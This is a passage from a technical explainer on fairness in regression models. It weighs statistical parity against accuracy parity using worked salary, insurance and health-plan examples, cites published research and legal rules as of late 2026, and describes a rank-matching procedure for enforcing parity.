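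When the groups differ only in spread, the average signed error is zero in each group, but predictions near the ends of the scale are still too low for one group and too high for the other. In the earlier example, the mean is 58 in both groups and the standard deviations are 10 in A and 5 in B. The halfway distribution has a standard deviation of 7.5, and if the noise variance is 36 in both groups, the MSE is 42.25 in both. People with a prediction of 73 earn 78 on average in A and 68 in B. At a prediction of 43 the gap reverses, and they earn 38 on average in A and 48 in B.

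If a firm must satisfy statistical parity anyway, adding accuracy parity helps the worse-served group. B's MSE falls from 100 to 61 in Case 1 and from 128 to 77 in Case 2, and no other common distribution makes the larger of the two groups' errors smaller. But both groups have larger errors than under the best predictions, which in Case 1 already satisfied accuracy parity, with an MSE of 36 in each group.

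The equality also holds only for the measure the firm chose. An RMSE of 7.8 is 13% of the average salary in A but 16% in B. Equalising average absolute errors instead of RMSE would make little difference in Case 2, where t would be about 0.62 instead of 0.64.

### Leaving part of the gap open

Meeting both criteria adds much less error if the firm tolerates some distance between the groups' predictions. If that distance may be as large as ε, the two groups' predictions need to move only W − ε in total instead of W. The table gives the smallest MSE that both groups can share.

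| Remaining distance between predictions | Case 1, MSE in both groups | Case 2, MSE in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (accuracy parity only) | 36 | 64 |
| 4.7 | 43 | 64 |
| 2 | 52 | 69 |
| 0 (both criteria exactly) | 61 | 77 |

The figures for Case 2 are the same in the first two rows. No model with these inputs can have an MSE below 64 in B, so exact accuracy parity requires the firm to raise A's MSE from 36 to 64. It can do that by lowering every prediction in A by 5.3, which adds 5.3², or about 28, to the MSE. This also narrows the gap between the groups to 4.7, less than half its original size, with no further loss of accuracy. The entire loss of accuracy falls on people in A.

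The firm can also limit statistical parity to the part of the salary scale that matters for a decision. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equal proportions only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires parity only above a threshold, and gives the example of a hospital that selects high-risk patients for intensive monitoring. Neither paper puts a condition on the groups' errors, but limiting statistical parity in this way combines well with accuracy parity.

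Suppose that in Case 1 the firm interviews everyone with a predicted salary of at least 70. With the best predictions, it interviews 15.9% of A and 2.3% of B. The firm can lower predictions between 70 and 74.7 in A to just under 70, and raise predictions between 64.7 and 70 in B to 70. It then interviews about 7% of each group. Most predictions don't change, and the MSE is about 36.5 in both groups, compared with 61 under full parity. At a cut-off of 60, however, the firm would still interview 50% of A and 16% of B.

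### A group-blind rule that meets both criteria

A model without access to the group cannot simply shift predictions for A one way and for B the other. A linear model may be able to satisfy statistical parity only by ignoring the inputs. Suppose the inputs follow normal distributions that are twice as variable in one group as in the other. Any weighted sum of the inputs is then twice as variable in that group too, so a linear model satisfies statistical parity only if it predicts the same number for everyone.

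Evgenii Chzhen and Nicolas Schreuder constructed a non-linear rule that does better in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*. It starts from the best group-blind prediction, the average target given the inputs alone, and has three steps:

1. For each set of inputs, find out whether it is more common in A or in B.
2. Take the surplus of A, meaning the people by whom A exceeds B at the inputs more common in A, and the surplus of B likewise. Rank each surplus by the best group-blind prediction.
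3. Give people at the same rank in the two surpluses the midpoint of their two predictions. Everyone else with the same inputs gets that prediction too. Inputs that are equally common in both groups keep their original prediction.

The table applies the rule to four types of CV.

| Best group-blind prediction | Share of A | Share of B | More common in | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 25% | B | 50 |
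| 50 | 20% | 30% | B | 60 |
| 60 | 30% | 20% | A | 50 |
| 70 | 35% | 25% | A | 60 |

Each type is 10 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. Predictions for the lower half of A's surplus (60) and the lower half of B's surplus (40) both change to their midpoint, 50, and predictions for the upper halves (70 and 50) change to 60. Afterwards 45% of each group has a prediction of 50 and 55% has a prediction of 60, so statistical parity holds. This is true in general, whatever the rule predicts for people outside the surpluses, because they are distributed identically in the two groups. The midpoint is equally far from both surpluses, so the average squared change is also the same in both groups, in this case 100.

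Chzhen and Schreuder call this average squared change a group's risk. They measure it against the best group-blind prediction, not the recorded target, so equal risks do not imply accuracy parity. In the earlier example of identical CVs but salaries 10 lower in B, no input is more common in either group, so the rule leaves every prediction unchanged and both risks are zero, but the MSEs against actual salaries are still 40 in A and 100 in B. The rule guarantees accuracy parity only if people with the same inputs earn the same on average in both groups and the noise is equal.

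Chzhen and Schreuder themselves argue that the rule is unsuitable for real use, because it depends on guessing each person's group from the inputs. In the table, 45% of B, the disadvantaged group, have CVs more common in A, so the rule lowers their predictions by 10 even though the correction is meant to help their group. The rule also reverses the order within each group, since someone whose best prediction was 60 gets 50 and someone whose best prediction was 50 gets 60.

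Other group-blind rules share part of this defect. According to Divol and Gaucher, if the best group-blind predictions violate parity and no input fully reveals the group, every group-blind model that satisfies parity ties or reorders some people within a group. Chzhen and Schreuder prefer to let the model use group membership. In the example, if salaries depend on the group only through the CV, a group-aware model at t = 0.5 satisfies both criteria with an excess MSE of 10 in each group, a tenth of the group-blind rule's. But it must treat some people with identical CVs differently.

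### Treating similar people similarly

Zhao approaches the two criteria through individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. Formally, the predictions for two people may differ by at most ρ times the distance between their inputs. Zhao proves that the groups' average absolute errors then differ by at most

√(ρ² + 1) × W₁,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of inputs and targets. If the model's predictions change slowly with the inputs, so does the size of its errors as one moves from one person's inputs and target to another's. Pairing each person in A with one in B so that the total movement is smallest gives an average movement of W₁, and the bound follows.

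The guarantee is weak when the targets differ. In the earlier example of identical CVs, salaries are 10 lower in B and the model predicts the average salary for each CV. If the CV enters the model as a single score equal to that average, ρ is 1. The groups' joint distributions are 10 apart, so the bound is about 14. With the 80/20 split and normal noise of Case 1, the average absolute error is 5.1 in A and 8.5 in B. The model treats people with identical CVs identically, yet accuracy parity fails by 3.5. Zhao suggests making W₁ smaller by training a network to represent the two groups' inputs alike. But W₁ also depends on the salaries, which no representation of the inputs can change, so the bound cannot fall below 10 in this example.

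Similar representations limit how far predictions can depart from statistical parity. If the groups' representations are within ε of each other and the final layer satisfies the ρ condition, the groups' predictions are within ρε of each other. Zhao trained the Law School network to make the representations similar. A second network estimates the distance between the two groups' representations by searching for the function whose average differs most between them, and the predictor's loss includes a penalty proportional to that estimate.

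The results, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Weight of the penalty | KS distance between predictions | Error gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.296 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.035 |

The overall error barely changed. Zhao attributes the lower error at a penalty weight of 1 to a side effect of the training method, which limits the size of the network's weights. Results varied a good deal between runs, and at the strongest penalty the KS distance of 0.048 has an error bar of 0.059.

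This small loss of accuracy is consistent with the lower bound, which depends on how far apart the groups' targets are. Zhao split 1,823 law students by gender and predicted their undergraduate grade average. At the strongest penalty, the two groups' errors add up to 0.069. If these are RMSEs, as Zhao defines error, exact parity is possible at that error if men's and women's grades are at most 0.069 apart, on a scale that runs at most from −1 to 1. If they are MSEs, the limit is about 0.37.

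A KS distance of 0.296 can also correspond to a small difference in predicted grades. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it corresponds to a gap of 0.76 standard deviations between the means. Closing that gap in a group-aware model raises the overall MSE by about 14% of the variance of the predictions. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.05, the increase would be 0.0004, which would hardly show in figures rounded to three decimals.

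The groups are also nearly the same size, at 45% and 55%, so the common distribution with the least error lies almost halfway between the two groups' distributions. Statistical parity then adds an error gap of only about 0.1 × W². An experiment with a small minority group and target distributions that are far apart would be a much harder test of whether the two criteria can improve together.

### Whether equal errors bring equal predictions

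*FairMT* works in the opposite direction and penalises the error gap. During training, it takes the group with the smallest average error as a reference and penalises the group whose error exceeds it by the most. The paper argues that shrinking this gap also reduces the KS distance between the groups' predictions.

Case 1 is a counterexample. The best predictions, with an MSE of 36, have no error gap, so the penalty is zero, yet the KS distance between the groups' predictions is 0.38. The penalty is also zero for the model that meets both criteria, but its MSE is 61, so training would select the best predictions instead. Closing an error gap can even increase the distance between the groups' predictions. In Case 2, where B's salaries are noisier than A's, the firm can equalize the errors by raising every prediction in A by 5.3 instead of lowering it. This raises A's MSE to 64 and increases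 the distance between the groups' predictions from 10 to 15.3.

Researchers have combined more criteria for yes/no targets. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) starts from a trained classifier that can use the group. For each group, the method finds which combinations of true and false positive rates the classifier can reach by changing its threshold or mixing thresholds at random. It then chooses a target combination for each group and changes as few decisions as possible to reach it. On COMPAS and a dataset of US incomes, the method approximately satisfied three criteria at once, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The criteria were statistical parity, separation, and equal proportions of true positives among the people flagged. Some tolerance is necessary because no useful classifier satisfies statistical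 parity and separation exactly when base rates differ.

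## Deciding which criterion to enforce

A firm that cannot afford both criteria has to choose one, and the error formulas alone don't settle the choice. Three questions about the use of the predictions do most of the work:

1. Is the recorded target the quantity that matters, or does it misstate that quantity for one group?
2. Do the predictions share out something people want, or do they plan something for each person, so that an error in either direction harms that person?
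3. Does a person gain or lose when the prediction is too high?

The target comes first because every measure of error, and so every claim about accuracy parity, depends on it.

### Is the recorded target the quantity that matters?

Suppose the whole gap of 10 in Case 1 is due to pay discrimination. People in B earn 50 on average, but employers who ignored group membership would pay them 60. The undistorted salary then equals the recorded salary in A and the recorded salary plus 10 in B.

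The unconstrained model was fitted to the recorded salaries, so its predictions for B are on average 10 below the undistorted salaries. Its MSE against the undistorted salaries is 36 in A and 36 + 100 = 136 in B. The parity model with the least error lowers every prediction in A by 2 and raises every prediction in B by 8. Its predictions are then on average 2 too low in both groups and its MSE is 40 in both, so the two criteria no longer conflict.

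| Salaries used to measure the error | Model | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Unconstrained | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Recorded | Statistical parity | 40 | 100 | 52 |
| Undistorted, whole gap is discrimination | Unconstrained | 36 | 136 | 56 |
| Undistorted, whole gap is discrimination | Statistical parity | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Undistorted, half the gap is discrimination | Unconstrained | 36 | 61 | 41 |
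| Undistorted, half the gap is discrimination | Statistical parity | 40 | 45 | 41 |

If half the gap is discrimination, the two models tie on overall error. The tie does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Let d be the part of the gap W that is discrimination, the same at every rank, and p the share of A. Against undistorted salaries, the overall MSE under parity minus that of the unconstrained model is

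p(1 − p) × W × (W − 2d).

This is negative whenever d is more than half of W. For the people in B alone, the parity model is more accurate once d exceeds 4, a slightly lower threshold.

A firm that knows d can do better than parity by adding 10 to every recorded salary in B before training, which gives an MSE of 36 in both groups. Parity gives an MSE of 40 because it computes the compromise from the distorted salaries and so lowers predictions in A unnecessarily. If the firm believes that half the gap is discrimination, it can enforce parity partially and leave a distance of 5 between the groups' predictions. That lowers A by 1 and raises B by 4, so both groups end up 1 too low, with an MSE of 37. The right tolerance for statistical parity is the part of the gap that the firm considers genuine.

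Statistical parity corrects a distorted average but does not reduce noise. In Case 2, with the whole gap in the target due to discrimination, it reduces the MSE in group B from 164 to 68. The MSE in group A is 40, so an error gap of 28 remains because of unequal noise.

The recorded data are not enough to determine d, because any value of d is compatible with the same CVs, groups and salaries. Other evidence is needed, such as a comparison of people who do the same job.

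### Formal results on distorted targets

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study the problem for a yes/no target. They start with two groups that have equal base rates and for which the best classifier is equally accurate. They then damage the training data for the disadvantaged group B by deleting some of its true positives, relabelling some as negatives, or both. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates in the two groups. Among classifiers that satisfy it, the one with the lowest error on the damaged data is the best classifier for the undamaged population. This holds for any amount of damage in their model if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier errs on fewer than a third of people.

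Blum and Stangl conclude that statistical parity is inadequate for this purpose. In their counterexample, half of each group are positives, but half of B's positives are missing from the data. The best classifier then accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B, so it violates statistical parity on this data.

Statistical parity can help when labels are wrong, because it does not use them. Suppose half of each group deserve a loan, B makes up 20% of applicants, and the data record 60% of B's deserving applicants as undeserving. An unconstrained classifier rejects everyone in B, since most of B's deserving applicants carry a negative label. Under parity, rejecting everyone in B would require rejecting everyone in A too, which would contradict 44% of the labels. Accepting exactly the deserving applicants in both groups contradicts only 6%, so parity recovers the right classifier.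 Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give exact conditions for this recovery. For mislabelling alone, with labels otherwise free of noise, B's share of applicants times the proportion of its deserving applicants who are mislabelled must be below one half. Here it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Taken literally, their conditions also hold in Blum and Stangl's example of missing people, where the best classifier fails parity on the damaged data, so the result is a safer guide to wrong labels than to missing people.

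These results assume that the groups would be equal without the damage. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) makes this assumption explicit by treating the training labels as wrong when judged against a classifier that satisfies statistical parity. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives a formula for the unbiased labels from the recorded ones and a fairness constraint. A firm that enforces parity to correct for the damage is therefore making a factual claim about what the target would have been without it.

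For a continuous target, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, analyse linear regression. If the difference between the recorded target and the true quantity correlates with an input, the errors of a regression on the recorded target correlate with that input too. Its MSE against the true quantity is at least

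MSE of a regression on the true quantity + average squared difference between the two regressions' predictions.

In Case 1 with full discrimination, the predictions differ by 10 for a fifth of the people, so the bound is 36 + 0.2 × 100 = 56, which equals the overall MSE in the table.

Mikhaeil and colleagues propose modelling how the recorded target arises. In their diabetes example, surveys record diagnoses, and uninsured people tend to need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. Their model therefore gives the uninsured a higher threshold for diagnosis, based on public health research. This lets it predict the disease itself. Where outside knowledge is limited, they recommend varying the assumption and reporting how the predictions change. A firm can do the same with d.

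Few datasets include both a distorted target and a better one. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset of 856 pupils with both people's guesses about school results and the actual results. They trained classifiers on the guesses. Fairness methods lowered accuracy measured against the guesses but raised it measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small and the outcome is yes/no, but the experiment shows that a measured loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness can be a product of the labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work by Wick and colleagues that reached the same conclusion with simulated labels.

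### When spending stands in for illness

A continuous target can be measured accurately and still be the wrong quantity to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The programme is meant for patients with complex health needs, but the model predicts health care costs. Because Black patients have less access to care, the US health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients.

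The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

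Neither parity criterion would have exposed this. The average score percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for white patients, so an auditor comparing only averages would have found the model close to statistical parity. Measuring errors against recorded costs would not have helped, because unequal access had already affected those costs. The remedy was a better target. Enforcing strict parity would have been wrong, since equal scores understate the need of the sicker group. The recorded gap was too small in this case, whereas in Case 1 it was too large.

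### Do the predictions share out a benefit or plan for each person?

Some predictions decide who gets something scarce, such as an interview, a loan or a place in a care programme. Candidates want a higher prediction than other people get, whether or not it is accurate. Statistical parity regulates how high each group's predictions are, so an employer who selects by them interviews equal proportions of both groups.

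Equal proportions are fair only if the groups have equal claims to the benefit. The groups have equal claims in the salary example with full discrimination, assuming people deserve equal pay, but not in the care programme, where one group is sicker.

Other predictions are used to plan something for one person, and nobody else gains from an error. For example, a model might predict drug doses for two groups whose needs really differ, with the numbers of Case 1 in milligrams. Enforcing statistical parity with the least overall error would give everyone in B 8 mg too much and everyone in A 2 mg too little, which harms both groups. Accuracy parity is the relevant criterion because it tests whether patients in B run a larger risk of a wrong dose than patients in A.

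In Case 2, the typical error is 8 mg for group B and 6 mg for group A. A hospital should look for better measurements in B, such as a blood test, because making A's doses less accurate would help no one. A cap on each group's error fits this aim better than requiring equal errors.

An employer may use a predicted salary to rank applicants, who have an interest in where they rank. A job seeker may use the same prediction to decide which offer to accept, and needs it to be accurate. The choice of criterion therefore depends on how the prediction is used, and a firm that sells one model to several customers may need a different criterion for each.

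### Does over-prediction help or hurt?

Enforcing statistical parity raises predictions for the group with the lower average target and lowers them for the other group. Whether this helps the first group depends on whether a higher prediction benefits or harms a person. Accuracy parity on squared error does not distinguish overprediction from underprediction.

When a firm uses predictions to set pay offers, a high prediction helps the applicant. If the firm bases its offers on the best predictions in Case 1, it satisfies accuracy parity but reproduces the gap of 10 in its new staff's salaries, which then become training data for the next model. Under statistical parity, offers average 58 in both groups. If the gap reflects discrimination, B gets most of the increase it is owed. If the gap reflects real differences in the work, the firm overpays B, and some people in A will leave for an employer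 that pays them 60.

In insurance pricing, a high prediction hurts customers because they pay more. Suppose the numbers in Case 1 are expected yearly claims in tens of euros, so that people in A cost €600 on average and people in B €500. Statistical parity sets the average price at €580 in both groups, so people in B pay €80 more than they cost the insurer and people in A pay €20 less. This benefits the group with higher claims, which may not be the disadvantaged one. Accuracy parity allows each group to pay its expected cost, even when a group's claims are higher through no fault of its members, for instance because of pollution where they live. Whether other customers should share that cost is a question of solidarity that cannot be settled by measuring prediction error.

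**Health-plan payments.** A high prediction helps here too, although the money goes to the insurer, not the patient. Several US health insurance markets use a formula to predict each enrollee's spending and pay the plan accordingly, so that plans don't lose money on sick people. Zink and Rose (2019) explain in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* that when the formula predicts too little for a group, insurers lose money on its members and adjust the drugs, services and doctors they cover to make the plan less attractive to that group. They focus on people with mental health and substance use disorders, about 20% of the US population. In their illustration, these people cost $10,000 on average and the formula predicts $8,000.

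Statistical parity would make this worse. If everyone else costs $5,000 on average, the equal average payment would be $6,000 for both groups. A plan would lose an average of $4,000 on each person with such a disorder and gain an average of $1,000 on each of the others. Zink and Rose write that enforcing similar predictions "would be unfair to both" groups.

Equal MSE is not the right goal either, since it does not prevent systematic underpayment. Zink and Rose instead use the average signed error, which is −$2,000 in their illustration, and the difference between the groups' signed errors. *Limitations of P-Values and R² for Stepwise Regression Building* (2018) explains why payment formulas need to fit groups more than individuals. A health plan has to accept every applicant, but it can discourage a whole group from enrolling by offering poor mental health care. It has no reason to do so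 if the payment errors cancel within the group.

Zink and Rose add the signed error to the regression as a constraint or a penalty. They applied these methods to a random sample of 100,000 enrollees, using age, sex and diagnoses from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. Their results and simulations show that group fairness can improve by as much as 98% with a loss of about 4% in overall fit. They caution that all their measures assume unbiased spending data. If a group has received too little care, a formula that matches its past spending will preserve the shortfall, as in the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

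### The case for and against each criterion

The main argument for statistical parity is that the recorded target, even when accurate, carries past injustice into future decisions. If one group attended worse schools, its members may really be less productive today, and an employer who pays by predicted productivity will leave their children with less money for schooling. Parity interrupts that cycle, and an auditor can verify parity without relying on the target.

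The objection to statistical parity is that it ignores real differences in need or risk. Health plans are underpaid for sick enrollees, patients get the wrong dose, and customers with low claims are overcharged. When the firm minimises overall error under parity, most of the error falls on the smaller group. Parity also constrains only the distribution of predictions, so it does not require the firm to choose well within a group. If the firm in Case 1 draws predictions for people in B at random from the common distribution, parity still holds, but the MSE is 300 in B and 40 in A. Even if discrimination explains the whole gap, the MSE in B measured against undistorted salaries is 240. Employers would interview equal proportions of both groups, but the interviewees from B would have been chosen at random and would be more likely to disappoint. A firm that enforces statistical parity should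 therefore still measure the errors in each group.

Accuracy parity allows the groups to differ in the target but requires the model to predict equally well for each. Enforcing it does not reduce accuracy when the noise is equal across groups, as in Case 1. When it fails, the firm learns which group it knows too little about, which is useful even if the firm does not intend to equalise anything.

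Accuracy parity has two serious weaknesses. First, a firm can satisfy it by making predictions worse for the better-served group. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that this is the only way to satisfy the criterion if the firm cannot make predictions more accurate for the worse-served group. The paper also points to tasks where researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. Second, accuracy parity measures errors against the recorded target, even when discrimination has distorted it. With full discrimination in Case 1, the model that satisfies accuracy parity perfectly on recorded salaries has an error gap of 100 on undistorted salaries.

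Accuracy parity is the better default when the target is sound and people rely on the predicted value itself. Statistical parity is easier to justify when high predictions bring a benefit, the groups have equal claims to that benefit, and there is evidence that the target understates one group. If the target is wrong and the firm can obtain a better one, replacing it is better than enforcing either criterion.

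### Which causes of a gap are acceptable

Often part of a gap seems legitimate and part does not. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divide the gap by its causes. Group membership may affect the outcome directly, or indirectly through characteristics such as education. The two may also be linked through background factors that the group does not influence, such as age, which they call a spurious effect. For each path, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a business necessity, a term from US discrimination law for a job-related reason. The rule is then:

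- If a path is unacceptable, the gap it produces in the predictions should be zero.
- If a path is acceptable, the gap it produces in the predictions should equal the gap it produces in the actual target.

Suppose that in Case 1, unequal pay for the same CV accounts for 3 of the gap of 10, differences in experience for 4, and differences in age for 3. A firm that accepts experience and age as reasons for a gap should have a gap of 7 in its predictions. If it accepts none of the three causes, the gap should be zero, as under statistical parity. If it accepts all three, the gap should be 10, which the best predictions satisfy. Plečko and Bareinboim call this last case predictive parity, which is called sufficiency here. The incompatibility between statistical parity and sufficiency then reflects a disagreement over which causes are acceptable.

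They apply the rule to the COMPAS risk scores and imagine a court that accepts only differences due to age and sex. The table adds up their estimates in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-white defendants.

| Source of the gap | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Through offence history and current charge | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
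| Linked to age and sex | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The individual estimates have margins of error of 1 to 3 points. COMPAS fails the imagined court's test on the first two rows. The adjusted predictions pass, and age and sex account for their small gap. When Plečko and Bareinboim accepted more causes, the predictions became more accurate and moved further from statistical parity.

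The method depends on a correct causal diagram with no hidden common causes, which is a strong assumption for salaries or crime. People must still decide which causes of a gap are legitimate, which is the hardest judgement. Whether experience is a legitimate reason for higher pay, for example, may depend on why women have less of it. The rule concerns average gaps, so it permits the unequal noise of Case 2. A firm that uses it to decide how large a gap in predictions to allow still needs a separate check on errors.

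### What the law requires in late 2026

The main EU and US rules on predicted numbers set no numerical standard for either criterion. They restrict inputs, require checks or forbid adjustments.

**Sex in EU insurance.** In the *Test-Achats* judgment of March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that let insurers price by sex on the basis of actuarial statistics. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to use sex to set individual premiums or benefits in new contracts. This makes prices group-blind but does not impose statistical parity. The European Commission's 2011 guidelines let insurers keep using factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right, so average premiums may still differ between men and women. The ruling is also an obstacle to group-aware methods for achieving parity,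 because these would charge a man and a woman with identical risk factors different prices.

**US home valuations.** A joint rule from six federal agencies on automated valuation models took effect on 1 October 2025 (FHFA, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, 2024). It requires lenders and others that use these models in mortgage decisions to have policies that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, provide for random sample testing and comply with nondiscrimination laws (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The rule does not specify an error measure or a permitted gap, so a lender could meet it by testing either dollar errors or percentage errors. Those two tests gave opposite answers for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Atlanta and Memphis. A House resolution introduced in February 2025 would nullify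 the Federal Reserve's part of the rule, but Congress.wiki lists no progress since then.

**The EU AI Act.** The Act classes systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk. Providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against those biases. They must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups. These accuracy rules are closer to auditing accuracy parity than to requiring it. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

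The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A group-aware model that shifts applicants' scores to a common distribution does much the same thing, so a US employer that uses one for hiring takes a legal risk. In 2023 the Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

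US law also discourages gaps between groups through the doctrine of disparate impact, which makes a neutral practice that harms a protected group unlawful unless it is a business necessity. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the doctrine is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can change. An employer may therefore have to justify a large gap in selection rates without being allowed to close it by adjusting scores by group. A safer response is to drop an input that predicts the target poorly but differs widely between groups.

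New York City is unusual in prescribing a measure for continuous scores. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but sets no pass mark. For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the proportion of each group that scores above the overall median, which measures statistical parity at a single cut-off. With the best predictions in Case 1, about 57% of A and 21% of B score above the median.

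All such checks need data on group membership, which firms often lack. The amended AI Act lets firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and Cooley notes that this now covers systems outside the high-risk class. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider legal basis among the changes firms should prioritise. Auditors without such data sometimes guess race from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) tested this on insurance premiums and found that the guesses shrink the measured gaps, because white customers misclassified as minority pull the minority groups' averages towards the white average. If a fifth of the people labelled B actually belong to A, and all the A labels are right, the gap of 10 in Case 1 appears as 8.

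## How to enforce statistical parity

A firm can enforce statistical parity by adjusting its model's predictions, without retraining the model. Chzhen and colleagues published the standard procedure for group-aware models in 2020. It finds where a person's prediction ranks within their group and replaces it with the value at the same rank in the barycenter, the common distribution that adds the least error.

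### Matching people by rank

The firm needs a model and a separate sample of people whose inputs and group it knows.

1. Fit any model that predicts the salary from the inputs and the group.
2. Run the model on everyone in the sample and add a tiny random number to each prediction.
3. Split each group's predictions into two halves and sort each half. One half is for finding ranks, the other for looking up values.
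4. For a new person, compute the prediction, add a tiny random number, and find its rank in the ranking half of the person's own group.
5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the lookup half of every group.
6. Average these values, weighted by each group's share of the population.

A person in group B of Case 1 has a predicted salary of 55. Predictions in B average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about 69% of B have a lower prediction. The prediction at the same rank in A is 65, and the adjusted prediction is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 = 63. In a sample of 800 people from A and 200 from B, this person would rank about 69th from the bottom out of 100 in B's ranking half. The firm would then look up the 276th of 400 values in A's lookup half and the 69th of 100 in B's.

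Only step 1 uses recorded salaries. The other steps depend on how the predictions are distributed in each group, which the firm can work out from inputs and group labels alone. This helps a lender, for example, which knows every applicant's inputs but learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan.

The random number gives distinct ranks to people with the same prediction, such as those in the same branch of a decision tree. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a random number of at most 0.00001 in either direction, which barely changes the prediction itself. But when many people are tied, their ranks within the tie are random. Suppose 30% of B share a prediction of 48 and occupy the ranks from the 30th to the 60th percentile. Predictions at those ranks in A run from 54.8 to 62.5, so the adjusted predictions in B run from 53.4 to 59.6. Two people in B with identical CVs can therefore get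 adjusted predictions that differ by about 6.

### How much of the gap remains

Ranks estimated from a sample are not exact, so a gap between the groups' predictions remains on new people. Chzhen and colleagues show that, for any model and any distribution of the data, the KS distance between the groups' adjusted predictions is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's sample.

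| People in the smaller group's sample | Bound on the KS distance |
|---|---|
| 35 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.42 |
| 3,600 | 0.10 |
| 14,400 | 0.05 |

KS cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for 35 people or fewer. It is also conservative. With samples of 800 and 200, the ranks come from halves of 400 and 100 people, and the remaining gap behaves like the KS distance between two random samples of those sizes from the same distribution. That distance is typically about 0.10, compared with a gap of 0.38 before the adjustment in Case 1.

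Chzhen and colleagues also prove a much smaller bound of 2/(N + 2), which is about 0.01 for 200 people and drops to zero if the groups' samples are equally large. This bound compares the groups after averaging over all the samples the firm might have drawn, so a sample that favours A offsets one that favours B. The larger bound is the relevant one for a firm that adjusts its model once, with one sample.

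### Results on five data sets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the procedure on the crime data and four sets of grades, using 30 random splits of each dataset. One set of grades covers 20,649 US law students and another covers respondents to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, both grouped by race. The other two cover 649 Portuguese pupils and 5,000 students at an unnamed university, both grouped by gender. The table shows the results with random forests. Its middle columns show the method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, which constrains the model during training.

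| Data | No constraint: MSE | KS | Constrained in training: MSE | KS | Rank matching: MSE | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law students | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| University | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

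Rank matching left the smallest gap on every data set and had the largest error. Its KS distance was on average about 53% lower than constrained training's, and its MSE was about 12% higher. The two methods reached different gaps, so these figures do not show which one has less error at the same gap.

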